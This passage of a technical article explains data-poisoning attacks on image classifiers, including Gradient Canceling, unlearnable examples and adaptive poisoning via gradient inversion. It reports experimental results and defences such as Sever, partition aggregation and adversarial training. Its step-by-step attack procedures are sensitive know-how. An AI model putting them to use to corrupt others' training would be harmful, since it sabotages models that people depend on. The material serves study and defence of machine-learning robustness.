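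In the smallest two-layer network, it is possible to calculate what the attacker still has to do. With both parameters equal to θ, the slope is zero at θ = 0, but this point is the hump between the two valleys, so training moves away from it. Adding poisoned examples (x, y) at a ratio of ε_d to the clean example x = 1, y = 1 changes the slope to

2θ[(1 + ε_d x²)θ² − (1 + ε_d xy)]

The hump becomes a valley only when ε_d xy is −1 or lower. With ε_d = 0.1 and x = 1, the label has to be at most −10. If inputs and labels must lie between −1 and 1, the attacker needs at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones to make training stop at this point, even though the gradient there is zero without any poison.

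Lu and colleagues note that adding requirements such as curvature or stability to their definition would exclude humps like this one. Even then, a network's loss can have many valleys, and the starting weights and batch order influence which one training enters. When Lu and colleagues retrained networks at the estimated threshold, accuracy fell about as much as it did in the target models, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that training found the same parameters.

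An attack can also succeed without the parameters ever converging. An adaptive poisoner can push them a little further at every step, and a network that never converges is as useless as one that converges to bad parameters. Reachability therefore limits which models fixed poison can keep stable, but not all the damage an adaptive poisoner can do.

Another way to find the limits is to track how far an attacker could move the parameters during training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) computes, at each step, a range for every parameter that contains all the values an attacker could cause. In one test, the attacker could alter up to 2,000 examples per batch, changing each input value by at most 0.02, and tried to push chosen parameters as far as possible. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean one, while the computed ranges were wider. The farthest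 this attacker could move the parameters lies between the attack results and the limits of the ranges, and the gap between the two is still large.

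## Poison chosen before training: how far it falls short

Most real poisoners can't watch a model train. They post or upload their examples, and someone else later trains on them along with other data. Against neural networks, poison fixed in advance has done far less damage than an attacker could do by changing the parameters directly. Either researchers haven't found the best poison yet, or a small share of poison can't do much more damage than this.

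### Foreseeing the result of retraining

A fixed poisoner has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise L_val(w*) over the poison P, where w* minimises L_train(w) over the clean data and P

L_val is the loss on clean images that the attacker has set aside. The inner problem is ordinary training. Each time the attacker changes the poison, training produces different final weights, and L_val depends only on those weights.

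In a model with one parameter, the attacker can calculate the end point. Suppose the model predicts y as θx, every clean example is x = 1, y = 1, and the attacker adds three examples with x = 1 and label p for every 100 clean ones. Training ends at

θ = (1 + 0.03p) / 1.03

Raising p by 1 therefore raises θ by about 0.029, and an attacker who wants θ = 0 needs p = −33.3.

Neural networks have no such formula. The poison affects L_val only through the trained parameters, so the attacker needs to know the rate at which those parameters change with each poisoned pixel. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, call the exact problem intractable because each small improvement to the poison would require differentiating back through an entire training run.

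If training has settled at a minimum, there is a shortcut:

dw*/dp = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L_train/∂w∂p

H is the curvature of the training loss. In the example, H is 1.03 and the other factor is −0.03, which again gives 0.029. For a network with 1.6 million parameters, H is a table of about 2.6 trillion numbers.

The back-gradient attack, which Luis Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces full training with a limited number of steps and differentiates back through them. It produces one poisoned example at a time. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) proposed a faster attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). It alternates between 20 training steps for a copy of the victim's model and one step that improves the poison. The poison step uses the curvature formula without writing H out in full. A separate network generates all the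 poisoned images from clean ones, so a larger batch of poison takes no longer to make.

Both attacks did little harm on the full MNIST set of digits at a poisoning ratio of 3%. The back-gradient attack took 239 hours to prepare and lowered a three-layer network's accuracy by 0.37 percentage points. TGDA lowered it by 1.50 points and took 15 hours to prepare. The back-gradient attack had looked stronger in its original tests, which used only 1,000 training images. Lu and colleagues found that its effect shrinks as the training set grows, even when the poisoning ratio stays the same.

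Their variations on TGDA show that the attack depends heavily on anticipating how the victim will retrain. When they stopped updating the copy of the victim's model, the damage to the three-layer network fell from 1.50 points to 0.02. They also tried an easier problem, maximising the loss on the training data, including the poison. The resulting poison slightly improved the accuracy of a convolutional network, a standard design for images. An attack can raise that loss by making the poison itself hard to fit, without affecting how the model handles clean images.

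### Gradient Canceling

In 2023, Lu and colleagues avoided the two-level problem by choosing the end point first. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, works as follows:

1. Take a cleanly trained model and overwrite its parameters, within a set limit, to get a bad target model w.
2. Compute the average gradient of the clean data at w.
3. Take some random clean images as the first version of the poison, and compute their average gradient at w.
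4. Adjust the pixels, but not the labels, to reduce ½‖g_clean(w) + ε_d · g_poison(w)‖².
5. Recompute the poison's gradient and repeat step 4, for 1,000 rounds in their experiments.

If the quantity in step 4 reaches zero, the target w is reachable, and training that arrives there can stay there. The attack takes much less computation than solving the two-level problem because the loop involves no training. But the loop doesn't ensure that training reaches w, so the researchers had to retrain each model from scratch to measure the damage.

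The search can also stall. In the earlier logistic regression, where every clean example is labelled "yes" and the attacker wants w = −0.25, the best poison at a ratio of 3% cancels only about 6% of the clean gradient at that w. Training with this poison ends near w = 1.7, and the model still classifies every clean example correctly.

### Why matching gradients suits single images

The attack in *Witches' Brew* also adjusts images until their gradients have a desired property, but it aims at a single test image. Let a be the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for that image, and let b be the total gradient of the poisoned images. The attacker keeps a cleanly trained model fixed and minimises

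1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This is zero when a and b point the same way, whatever their lengths. *Witches' Brew* ignores length because gradient lengths change so much during training that no poison could match them throughout.

Matching the direction of a can be enough to get one image misclassified. A small training step lowers the loss on the wrong label whenever its gradient is less than 90 degrees from a, and an image near the border between two classes needs only a slight change in the model to cross it. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues used this attack on 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes, trying all nine wrong labels for each. With 1% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded 79% of the time on average, but results varied widely. It succeeded in every trial for 59% of the image-label combinations, and in fewer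 than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

An availability attack also has to overcome the clean data's influence on training, so Gradient Canceling accounts for both that influence and the length of the gradients.

### The 2023 comparison

Lu and colleagues compared Gradient Canceling with TGDA and with a version of gradient matching that they adapted to lower overall accuracy. The attacker knew the architecture and the clean training data. The researchers retrained each network from scratch on the clean and poisoned data until training converged, using the same random seed for every attack. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, at different poisoning ratios. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and the ResNets are deeper convolutional networks. The last column gives the target model's drop in accuracy when the attacker overwrites the parameters directly.

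| Data and model | Accuracy without attack (%) | TGDA, 3% | Gradient matching, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 10% | Gradient Canceling, 100% | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
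| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 24.8 |

At the same ratio of 3%, Gradient Canceling did about two and a half times as much damage to ResNet-18 as TGDA did. The network still classified 81% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The MNIST figures overstate the harm a real attacker could do, because the poisoned images could have pixel values that no real image has. At a ratio of 3%, forcing the values back into the valid range reduced the damage from 22.8 to 11.3 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 points for the convolutional network. If the CIFAR-10 images also went beyond the valid range, a real attacker would do less harm than reported there too.

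A defence called Sever removes examples before training if their gradients stand out along the direction in which gradients vary most. On MNIST at 3%, it cut the damage to logistic regression from 22.8 to 12.8 points and the damage to the convolutional network from 9.6 to 5.6. It helped much less against poison images with valid pixels, which do less harm but have gradients that are harder to tell from those of clean examples. With these images, it cut the damage to the convolutional network only from 5.9 to 4.4 points.

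### Poisoning nearly all the data

Some fixed attacks do reduce networks' accuracy to chance level, but they alter the whole training set. People who want to stop others from training on images they publish can add faint patterns before release. Researchers call the altered images "unlearnable examples". The publisher is the attacker, and the victim is whoever collects the images.

Fowl and colleagues made such images without solving the two-level problem. They took a cleanly trained network and changed each training image by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels to raise that network's loss, keeping the original label. A new ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images got 6.25% of clean test images right, worse than guessing.

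The network fitted the altered images almost perfectly, but it learned the wrong associations. For example, a dog image altered so that the first network classifies it as a cat contains faint cat features but keeps the label "dog". A network trained on many such images learns to associate cat features with the label "dog", so it labels real cats as dogs.

This strategy depends on having no clean images to contradict the false associations. Fowl and colleagues left part of the training data clean and measured ResNet-18's accuracy, in per cent, with and without the altered images:

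| Share of the data left clean | Clean part alone | Clean part plus altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.3 | 85.3 |
| 20% | 87.9 | 88.2 |
| 50% | 92.5 | 92.2 |
| 80% | 93.9 | 93.7 |

With 10% of the data clean, the altered images even helped slightly. An attacker who controlled 90% of the data did less damage than Gradient Canceling did with 3% added poison.

Other methods also lose most of their effect when some of the data is clean. Lu and colleagues tested a method by Hanxun Huang and colleagues that adds patterns to images to make them too easy to fit, so that the network learns the patterns instead of the objects. ResNet-18's accuracy was 19.9% when all the data had these patterns and 86.9% when four-fifths did. Adding images of this kind as poison at a ratio of 3% lowered accuracy by 0.19 points. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports only a slight fall in accuracy when its newer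 method alters 10%, 20% or 30% of the images.

In a mixture with clean data, the patterns from *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) did more harm. Training on only the clean 5% of the data gave about 75% accuracy. Adding the other 95%, all of it altered, lowered accuracy by about 9 points, but the network stayed far above chance.

The victim can also weaken full-dataset attacks by training differently. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) found that most of the altered CIFAR-10 sets it tested reduced networks to chance accuracy at the usual learning rate. With smaller learning rates and early stopping, accuracy peaked much higher, at over 60% for some attacks. Adversarial training, which perturbs each image during training so that the network learns to ignore small changes, restored accuracy to 83% against the attack by Fowl and colleagues. *A Comprehensive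 Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) found that adversarial training and simple image transformations also weaken a well-known attack designed to work without knowledge of the victim's model.

### A recent attack with very little poison

In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add only 200 poisoned images to 60,000 clean ones (0.33%). They exploit a weakness of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every training image, no gradient passes through it, and training may never revive it.

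The attackers first put their own copy of the network into a bad state. In one version, they train the copy on 75 clean examples in a harmful order, choosing them one at a time to make the sum of a layer's weights as low as possible. In another, they rearrange the weights directly. They then use gradient inversion to make images whose gradients match reference gradients computed in that bad state, and add these images to the victim's training data under a single digit label. The victim starts from its own random parameters and shuffles the data, so the attackers control neither the starting point nor the order.

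After five passes through the data, most of the poisoned networks were about 86% to 88% accurate, compared with 96% without poison. This is a strong result for so few images, but each condition was run only once, on a small network. Some networks recovered within the five passes, and others might have recovered with longer training. Lu and colleagues trained until convergence, so their figures are not directly comparable with these.

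More poison did not make this attack stronger. When Li and colleagues added 200 images for each of the ten digits, 2,000 in all, accuracy dropped to about 85% but then returned almost to normal. One possible explanation is that the single-label poison mainly ruins accuracy on one digit. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so a network that gets one digit entirely wrong loses about ten points. Overall accuracy isn't enough to confirm this.

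None of these small-share attacks brings a neural network to chance level, even though TGDA, Gradient Canceling and the ReLU attack all assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training data. An attacker who has to guess the architecture can do much less damage. On MNIST, TGDA poison designed for logistic regression lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.12 points, compared with 1.50 for poison designed for that network. But poison designed for the convolutional network transferred well to the other two models.

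### What certificates can rule out

A certificate is a proof that no poison within certain limits, however well chosen, can cause more than a given amount of harm.

The most exact certificates so far apply only to tiny problems. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the poison, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. A solver that finds the optimal solution has found the worst possible attack and proved that no other attack is worse. The proof holds for one set of starting parameters and one order of the data.

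The tests used single-layer models and datasets with at most 320 training examples. On one set of 100 points, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour for up to five flipped labels, but not for six or more. Earlier methods, which overestimate what an attacker can do at each step, could guarantee only 0% accuracy in these tests. In a regression test where the attacker could shift 50 of the 320 labels by a limited amount, the best attack kept the training loss oscillating. An attacker who chooses the poison before training but knows the order of the batches can therefore disrupt training itself, as well as change the final model.

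Another kind of certificate works for larger models but requires a different training method. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. One poisoned example can change only one vote, so a limited number of poisoned examples cannot overturn a clear majority. Lu and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 3,000 parts and a poisoning ratio of 0.8%. For the convolutional network, the guarantee covered about half of the test images.

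The defence reduced accuracy more than the attack did. Splitting the data so finely lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 99.1% to 93.2%, and Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy further, to 91.6%. Without the defence, the attacked network still scored 96.4%, so the operator would have been better off without it against this attack, though its guarantee may be worth having against a stronger one.

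### Weak attacks or real limits

Much of the early shortfall came from weak attacks. Gradient Canceling did more damage than TGDA with the same share of poison, and TGDA itself did more damage when Lu and colleagues ran it with ten times as much computation. In 2025, Logan Engstrom and colleagues reported that they could differentiate through whole training runs efficiently enough to make poison far more harmful than that of earlier availability attacks. The two-level problem may therefore be more tractable than it looked in 2021.

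The choice of target also matters, because a model that gives the same wrong answers with less confidence is easier to reach. When Lu and colleagues halved every parameter of their logistic regression target on MNIST, its accuracy stayed the same, but the damage from 3% poison nearly doubled, from 23 to 44 points. For the convolutional network, the damage rose from 9.6 to 12.0 points.

There is also evidence that poisoning has limits. The reachability threshold rules out some targets at low poisoning ratios, whatever the search method. When Lu and colleagues chose harsher targets on MNIST, the combined gradient stopped shrinking before it reached zero, even with as much poison as clean data. Overwriting the convolutional network's parameters more aggressively could reduce its accuracy to 13%, close to chance, but such a target is harder to reach with poison.

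These limits don't explain the whole gap, however. For ResNet-18, the estimated threshold for the chosen target was a poison-to-clean ratio of 1.29, yet poison at a ratio of 0.03 did 63% of the target's damage. An attacker can evidently do much of the harm without reaching the target. The slow rise in damage, from 13.7 points at a ratio of 0.03 to 18.3 at a ratio of 1, isn't evidence of a general limit either, since the target model itself loses only 21.7 points.

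No theorem rules out reducing a neural network to guessing with a small share of fixed poison. But the same examples have to do harm from the random starting point to the end of training, while the gradients they produce keep changing. Better optimisation may not remove this handicap, which an adaptive poisoner can avoid by replacing the examples at every step.

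## Building training examples that imitate a malicious gradient

An adaptive poisoner can replace the examples at every training step but needs a way to find harmful ones. Bouaziz and colleagues, in work first posted in October 2024, borrowed a method from privacy research. Their poisoner computes the vector a gradient attacker would send at the current parameters, then searches for images whose average gradient is as close to it as possible.

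### Gradient inversion as a privacy attack

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that the gradients people share in federated learning can give away their private data. Their attacker knows the parameters and sees the gradient g* that someone computed on a private example. The attacker makes up a random input x and label y, computes the gradient ∇L(x, y) that they would produce, and adjusts both to reduce

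‖∇L(x, y) − g*‖²

This search, which researchers call gradient inversion, changes the data and keeps the parameters fixed, the reverse of ordinary training.

For example, suppose a model predicts y as θx, with θ = 0.5. The private example is x = 1, y = 0, and its gradient, (θx − y)x, is 0.5. Suppose the attacker already knows the label and guesses x = 0.5, which gives a gradient of 0.125. One step of gradient descent on the squared distance between the two gradients, with step size 1, raises x to 0.875 and its gradient to 0.38. The next step would raise x to 1.08. If the attacker knows that inputs never exceed 1, they can cap x at 1, where the gradients match exactly.

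The attacker needs to know how the gradient changes with the input, which is a second derivative, to decide which way to move x. ReLU units make this difficult because their slope jumps from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced them with smooth units, and in their tests the recovered images were almost identical to the originals. Batches of images were harder to recover, partly because the same images in a different order have the same average gradient. Adjusting one image at a time made the search faster and more stable.

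Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, made the attack work on deep networks with ReLU units. They matched only the direction of the gradient, by minimising 1 − cos(∇L(x, y), g*), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits the example, while the direction carries information about the image. They also kept pixel values within the valid range and added a small penalty that favours smooth images. With these changes, they recovered recognisable photographs from the gradients of a trained 152-layer network. They also recovered a few recognisable images from the average gradient of 100 images.

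### When no example has the required gradient

A malicious gradient comes from a formula such as μ − zσ, and there may be no training example that produces it. A privacy attacker, by contrast, knows that an exact match exists, because the private data produced the gradient. *Witches' Brew* also starts from a gradient that a real image can produce, the gradient of a test image with the wrong label.

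In the one-parameter model with θ at 0.5, if inputs and labels must lie between 0 and 1, no example has a gradient above 0.5. A search for an example with a gradient of 2 therefore ends at x = 1, y = 0, where the gradient is only 0.5.

Some privacy attacks solve for the images directly instead of searching for them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recover 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 this way, just by observing an honestly trained network. A poisoner would like such a fast method, but direct solutions rely on patterns that only real gradients have. For example, if a gradient comes from a real example, dividing a first-layer unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the same input for every unit. With a malicious gradient, one unit might give an input of 3 and another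 −4, and no single example can produce both.

A search may fail to find a matching example even when one exists. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, concluded that searches are unlikely to reconstruct private images from the gradients of modern high-performance networks, even when the gradient comes from a single image. They did not give the attacker any learned knowledge of what the private images look like, and such knowledge can make these attacks much stronger.

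This result is less discouraging for poisoners than it seems, because a poisoner can use any image that produces the desired gradient, while a privacy attacker has to recover the original image. In some of the networks that Valadi and colleagues tested, the gradient did not determine the image precisely enough to recover it, but that doesn't prevent poisoning. Poisoned images also don't have to look natural, so Bouaziz and colleagues leave out the penalty for rough images.

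### Giving both attackers the same access

To compare the attackers fairly, Bouaziz and colleagues describe all training as a set of sources that each send one message per step. A source can be a training example, a user account or a machine. The messages are gradients in federated learning and examples in centralised training, where the training process computes the gradients from them. The aggregator and the update rule then work the same way in both settings.

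Both attackers act at every step. They know the current parameters, the update rule and how honest sources produce their messages, but they have to estimate the honest gradients from their own auxiliary dataset.

This gives the poisoner much more access than usual and the gradient attacker somewhat less, because many studies let a gradient attacker see every honest gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues expected much of the apparent difference in harm to disappear once both attackers could intervene equally often.

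### One step of the attack

At each training step, the poisoner does the following:

1. Draw a batch from the auxiliary data and compute each example's gradient at the current parameters. This gives the mean g and the standard deviation σ for each parameter.
2. Use g and σ to work out the malicious gradient.
3. Take one or more starting images, compute their average gradient, and adjust their pixels to bring it closer to what the attack requires.
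4. Clip any pixel values that have left the permitted range, then repeat from item 3 with the adjusted images.
5. Add the finished images to the honest batch.

A gradient attacker stops after item 2 and sends the vector itself. The poisoner has to rely on the training process, which computes the gradients of all the images, combines them and updates the parameters. Both attackers then start again, because the old malicious gradient and the old images may no longer suit the new parameters.

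Clipping during the search works better than clipping only at the end, because the search can then adjust the unclipped pixels to make up for some of the effect that clipping removes. Zhu and colleagues could also adjust the label gradually by treating it as a list of probabilities, but a poisoner can't, because they have to submit an ordinary label such as "cat" or "dog".

### What the three objectives ask for

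Let p be the average gradient of the poisoned images. On the attacker's own data, the average that training would use is

m = (1 − α)g + αp

Bouaziz and colleagues turn each gradient attack into a quantity for the poisoner to minimise:

| Attack | What the gradient attacker ensures | What the poisoner minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | cos(m, g) = −1 | cos(m, g) |
| Orthogonal gradient | m · g = 0 | cos(m, g)² |
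| "A little is enough" | p = g − zσ | ‖p − (g − zσ)‖² |

The first two objectives concern the direction of the whole average, m. They don't specify how long the poisoned gradient should be, but when α is 0.01, it has to be at least 99 times as long as g to overcome the honest part.

If the poisoner can't produce such long gradients, the cosine is a poor guide. Suppose g has length 1 and the poisoner can produce any gradient of length 10. A gradient pointing exactly against g would slow training to 89% of its normal speed, but m would still point the same way as g, so the cosine would stay at 1, the worst value for the poisoner. The lowest cosine the poisoner can reach is about 0.995, with a gradient at about 96 degrees to g. That gradient mostly pushes the model sideways, and training continues at 98% of its normal speed. Minimising the dot product m · g would instead lead the poisoner to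 choose the gradient pointing exactly against g, which does more harm.

The orthogonal objective has the same solution in this example because every available cosine is positive, so the image with the lowest cosine also has the lowest squared cosine. The two attacks differ only when the poisoner can produce gradients long enough to turn m past a right angle.

The objective for "a little is enough" sets a target for every parameter, so both direction and length count. Writing T for the target g − zσ, the squared distance is

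‖p − T‖² = ‖p‖² − 2p · T + ‖T‖²

The last term doesn't depend on the poison. When T is much longer than any gradient the poisoner can produce, the middle term matters most, so the search favours gradients with the largest component in the direction of T. Suppose T is (−100, 0) and the poisoner can produce only the gradients (−1, 0) and (−5, 4). The first points in the same direction as T, but the second has five times the component in that direction and is closer to T, with a squared distance of 9,041 instead of 9,801. This objective therefore encourages long gradients even when the poisoner can't match the target, whereas the cosine objectives may not.

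All three objectives use the average gradient of the poisoned images. That is enough against plain averaging, but Multi-Krum scores each gradient separately, so each image's own gradient has to look ordinary too. For example, suppose the honest gradients are close to 0 and the target is −1. Two poisoned images with gradients of −11 and 9 have the right average, but Multi-Krum would probably discard both.

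### How large z can be

Bouaziz and colleagues choose z to move the aggregator's output as far as possible. Under plain averaging, this rule sets no limit on z. Against Multi-Krum, it usually gives a moderate z, unless there are more attackers than Multi-Krum tolerates. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version of the paper gives an upper limit for z, although any program that runs the search needs one.

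The choice of limit affects how easy the attack is to detect. With α = 0.01 and z = 1.5, the attackers shift each parameter's average gradient by 0.015σ. This is small because, in a batch of 100, differences between honest examples already move that average by about 0.1σ from step to step. Raising z to 100 makes the shift a full σ, and the attack then has little in common with the small, hard-to-detect shifts that Baruch and colleagues designed.

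A gradient attacker can keep increasing the damage by raising z, but a poisoner whose pixels must stay within a fixed range can't, because an image's gradient has a maximum length at any given parameters. Once the target gradient is far beyond that maximum, raising z further hardly changes which images come closest to it. Because the gradient attack has no such limit, its size is more uncertain than that of the poisoning attack that imitates it.

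### One poisoned step on XOR

Before attacking image classifiers, Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether a single permitted example could do serious harm to a small neural network. The task was XOR ("exclusive or"). Each input is a point in the unit square, labelled 1 if exactly one of its coordinates is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The points labelled 1 fill two opposite quarters of the square, so no straight line separates them from the rest, and a linear classifier can't do the task.

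The researchers trained the network on 1,000 points, using all of them at every step. They laid a regular grid over the square and gave each grid point the wrong label. For each grid point, they added enough copies of it to the training data to reach a chosen contamination level, ran one more training step on the trained network and measured accuracy on test data.

At a contamination level of 10%, or about 111 copies, the most damaging candidate brought the network's accuracy close to 50%, the level expected from guessing between two equally common classes. At 0.5%, or about five copies, one step wasn't enough, though Bouaziz and colleagues say several poisoned steps would be. A well-trained network has small gradients on clean data, so the clean examples probably did little to counteract the poisoned ones during that one step.

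The experiment had only two coordinates, so the researchers could try every point on the grid instead of using gradient inversion. For CIFAR-10, a grid with just two levels for each of an image's 3,072 colour values would contain 2³⁰⁷² images, far too many to try. The XOR result shows that very harmful examples can exist within the feasible set of a small non-convex problem, but it provides little evidence about how hard they are to find in a large one.

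Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that 10% is a high share and that a two-class task with such simple inputs may be unusually sensitive to flipped labels. The experiment also measured accuracy right after the poisoned step. If the attacker then stopped, further training on clean data might repair the damage.

### The cost of searching at every step

This poisoner needs a new search at every training step, while a privacy attacker can succeed with one. Geiping and colleagues used 4,800 iterations for some searches and up to 24,000 for others. Valadi and colleagues estimate that a typical attack takes about 10,000 iterations, or 100,000 if the attacker must also tune the search settings.

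At that rate, poisoning a whole training run would take a lot of computation. Suppose a network trains on 40,000 honest images in batches of 100, for 50 passes through the data. That is 20,000 steps, so a 4,800-iteration search at every step would take 96 million iterations in total. With one poisoned image per batch, the attacker would compute 4,800 image gradients for every 100 that honest training needs, and each iteration also requires second derivatives.

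A poisoner can probably use shorter searches, because the image doesn't have to resemble anything in particular. The parameters also change only slightly between most steps, so the previous step's images may be a good starting point. Bouaziz and colleagues don't report running times, but they say the heavy computation kept them from testing larger models and datasets. They suggest looking for ways to make the poison with less computation, including methods that don't start from a gradient attack.

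### How much the mismatch matters

Bouaziz and colleagues judge their poisoned examples by how much they reduce accuracy, and don't report how close the poisoned gradients came to the malicious ones. When an attack fails, it is therefore hard to tell whether no permitted image had a suitable gradient or one existed and the search missed it.

Valadi and colleagues developed a test that helps answer this question for privacy attacks. They move in a straight line from a random image to the private one, and check at each point whether a step towards the private image improves the match more than random steps of the same size. If it doesn't, the gradient gives the search little guidance. A poisoner can't use this test directly, because it requires knowing the right image in advance.

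Rounding alone can also make a search fail. For one object detector, the quantity to minimise changed by only about one part in ten billion along the whole line, which is too little to show up in standard-precision arithmetic. Higher precision solved the problem. A poisoner's failed search is therefore weak evidence that no harmful image exists.

For a small training step, only the part of the mismatch that lies along the honest gradient g changes how fast the loss falls. In a network with 1.6 million parameters, a random mismatch typically has less than a thousandth of its length along g. But the mismatch left by the search isn't random, and if the feasible set limits the length of the poisoned gradients, those gradients will consistently fall short in the direction the attacker needs most.

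A mismatch could make an attack stronger, since none of the three gradient attacks is the most harmful one possible. Bouaziz and colleagues still expect each imitation to do no more damage than the original. They suggest designing new gradient attacks that differ only slightly from honest gradients, because permitted images would be more likely to reproduce them.

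## What the experiments on neural networks showed

Bouaziz and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 under both kinds of attack. With plain averaging, false gradients always kept the main network no more accurate than guessing. Poisoned images reduced it to that level in some runs, but more often they only slowed training.

The main network has two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. About 95% of its 1.6 million parameters are in the first fully connected layer. The researchers also attacked a small vision transformer, which cuts each image into patches and learns how they relate. Training lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and α ranged from 0.01 to 0.48. They ran each setting four times, each time with new starting weights, new starting images for the poison and a new split of the data. They used the step size that worked best without an attack.

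### False gradients prevent learning from the start

The table gives the main network's best validation accuracy, in per cent, when the attacker sends gradients. Multi-Krum was set to tolerate 10% attackers.

| Training method | Gradient attack | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, with SGD or Adam | All three | 9.9–10.2 | 9.8–10.3 | 10.0–10.2 | 9.9–10.2 |
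| Multi-Krum, with SGD | Gradient ascent | 65.1 | 63.2 | 33.7 | 10.1 |
| Multi-Krum, with SGD | Orthogonal gradient | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 10.0 |
| Multi-Krum, with SGD | "A little is enough" | 41.7 | 15.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 |

SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and Adam is a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Each figure is the best accuracy from any epoch, so under plain averaging the network never learned anything, and saving its best version doesn't help. Even the orthogonal attack, which only stalls training, has this effect, because a network stalled at its random starting weights is no more accurate than chance.

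Multi-Krum stopped gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack almost completely at 5% contamination. It did much worse against the "a little is enough" attack, which reduced the network's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points while controlling 1% of the gradients.

### Poisoned images made SGD diverge

With SGD, plain averaging and α = 0.01, the poisoned versions of gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack slowed training only slightly, if at all. The poisoned version of "a little is enough" made three of the four runs diverge, although every poisoned image had valid pixel values. With more poison, accuracy rose more slowly or collapsed earlier.

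The objectives of the three poisons may explain the difference between them. The "A little is enough" objective rewards long gradients even when the poisoner can't reach the target, while the other two depend only on the gradient's direction. But Bouaziz and colleagues don't report the lengths of the poisoned gradients, so this explanation is a conjecture.

The smallest two-layer network shows how a few long steps can ruin a model. When both parameters equal θ and the only example is x = 1, y = 1, the gradient for each parameter is (θ² − 1)θ. Honest training with a step size of 0.1 normally settles at 1 or −1. But if something has pushed θ to 5, the next values are −7, 26.6 and −1,853. Each step overshoots both minima and lands where the gradient is larger, so the next step is longer.

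In this example, the runaway begins once θ² exceeds 1 + 2/γ, where γ is the step size. The threshold for |θ| is therefore about 4.6 when γ = 0.1 and about 14 when γ = 0.01. An attacker only has to push the parameters past this threshold, because training on clean data then makes them diverge. If something similar happened in the larger network, it would explain why accuracy collapsed so suddenly and how one run could escape. The result would also depend on the step size, which Bouaziz and colleagues chose for accuracy, not safety.

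### Adam slowed the poison's effect

When the main network trained with Adam, none of the poisons reduced its accuracy to chance level. The table gives the network's best validation accuracy, in per cent, and the epoch when it reached that accuracy.

| α | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal gradient | "A little is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.1 (epoch 4) | 67.1 (epoch 4) | 67.1 (epoch 4) |
| 0.01 | 66.4 (epoch 5) | 66.4 (epoch 5) | 66.3 (epoch 6) |
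| 0.05 | 66.5 (epoch 7) | 65.3 (epoch 7) | 66.3 (epoch 7) |
| 0.10 | 63.6 (epoch 19) | 63.9 (epoch 14) | 65.7 (epoch 10) |
| 0.20 | 61.2 (epoch 34) | 62.5 (epoch 17) | 62.1 (epoch 22) |

At 1% contamination, the poison lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. At 20%, gradient ascent lowered it by about six points, and the network took 34 epochs to reach its best accuracy instead of four. A delay like that would be expensive for a large model. But the epoch of best accuracy is an imprecise measure, because small fluctuations determine which epoch is best once accuracy has levelled off. The time needed to reach a fixed accuracy, such as 60%, would show the delay more clearly.

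### Why Adam doesn't stop false gradients

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, each step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · m/√v

If the gradient stays the same from step to step, m/√v is 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size, so Adam uses only the gradient's sign.

Suppose the honest gradient for one parameter is always 1 and the attacker supplies one message in 100. The table compares the two methods, counting the step without an attack as 1.

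| Attacker's gradient | Average gradient | Step with SGD | Step with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.49 | 0.49 downhill | 1 downhill |
| −199 | −1 | 1 uphill | 1 uphill |
| −10,000 | −99 | 99 uphill | 1 uphill |

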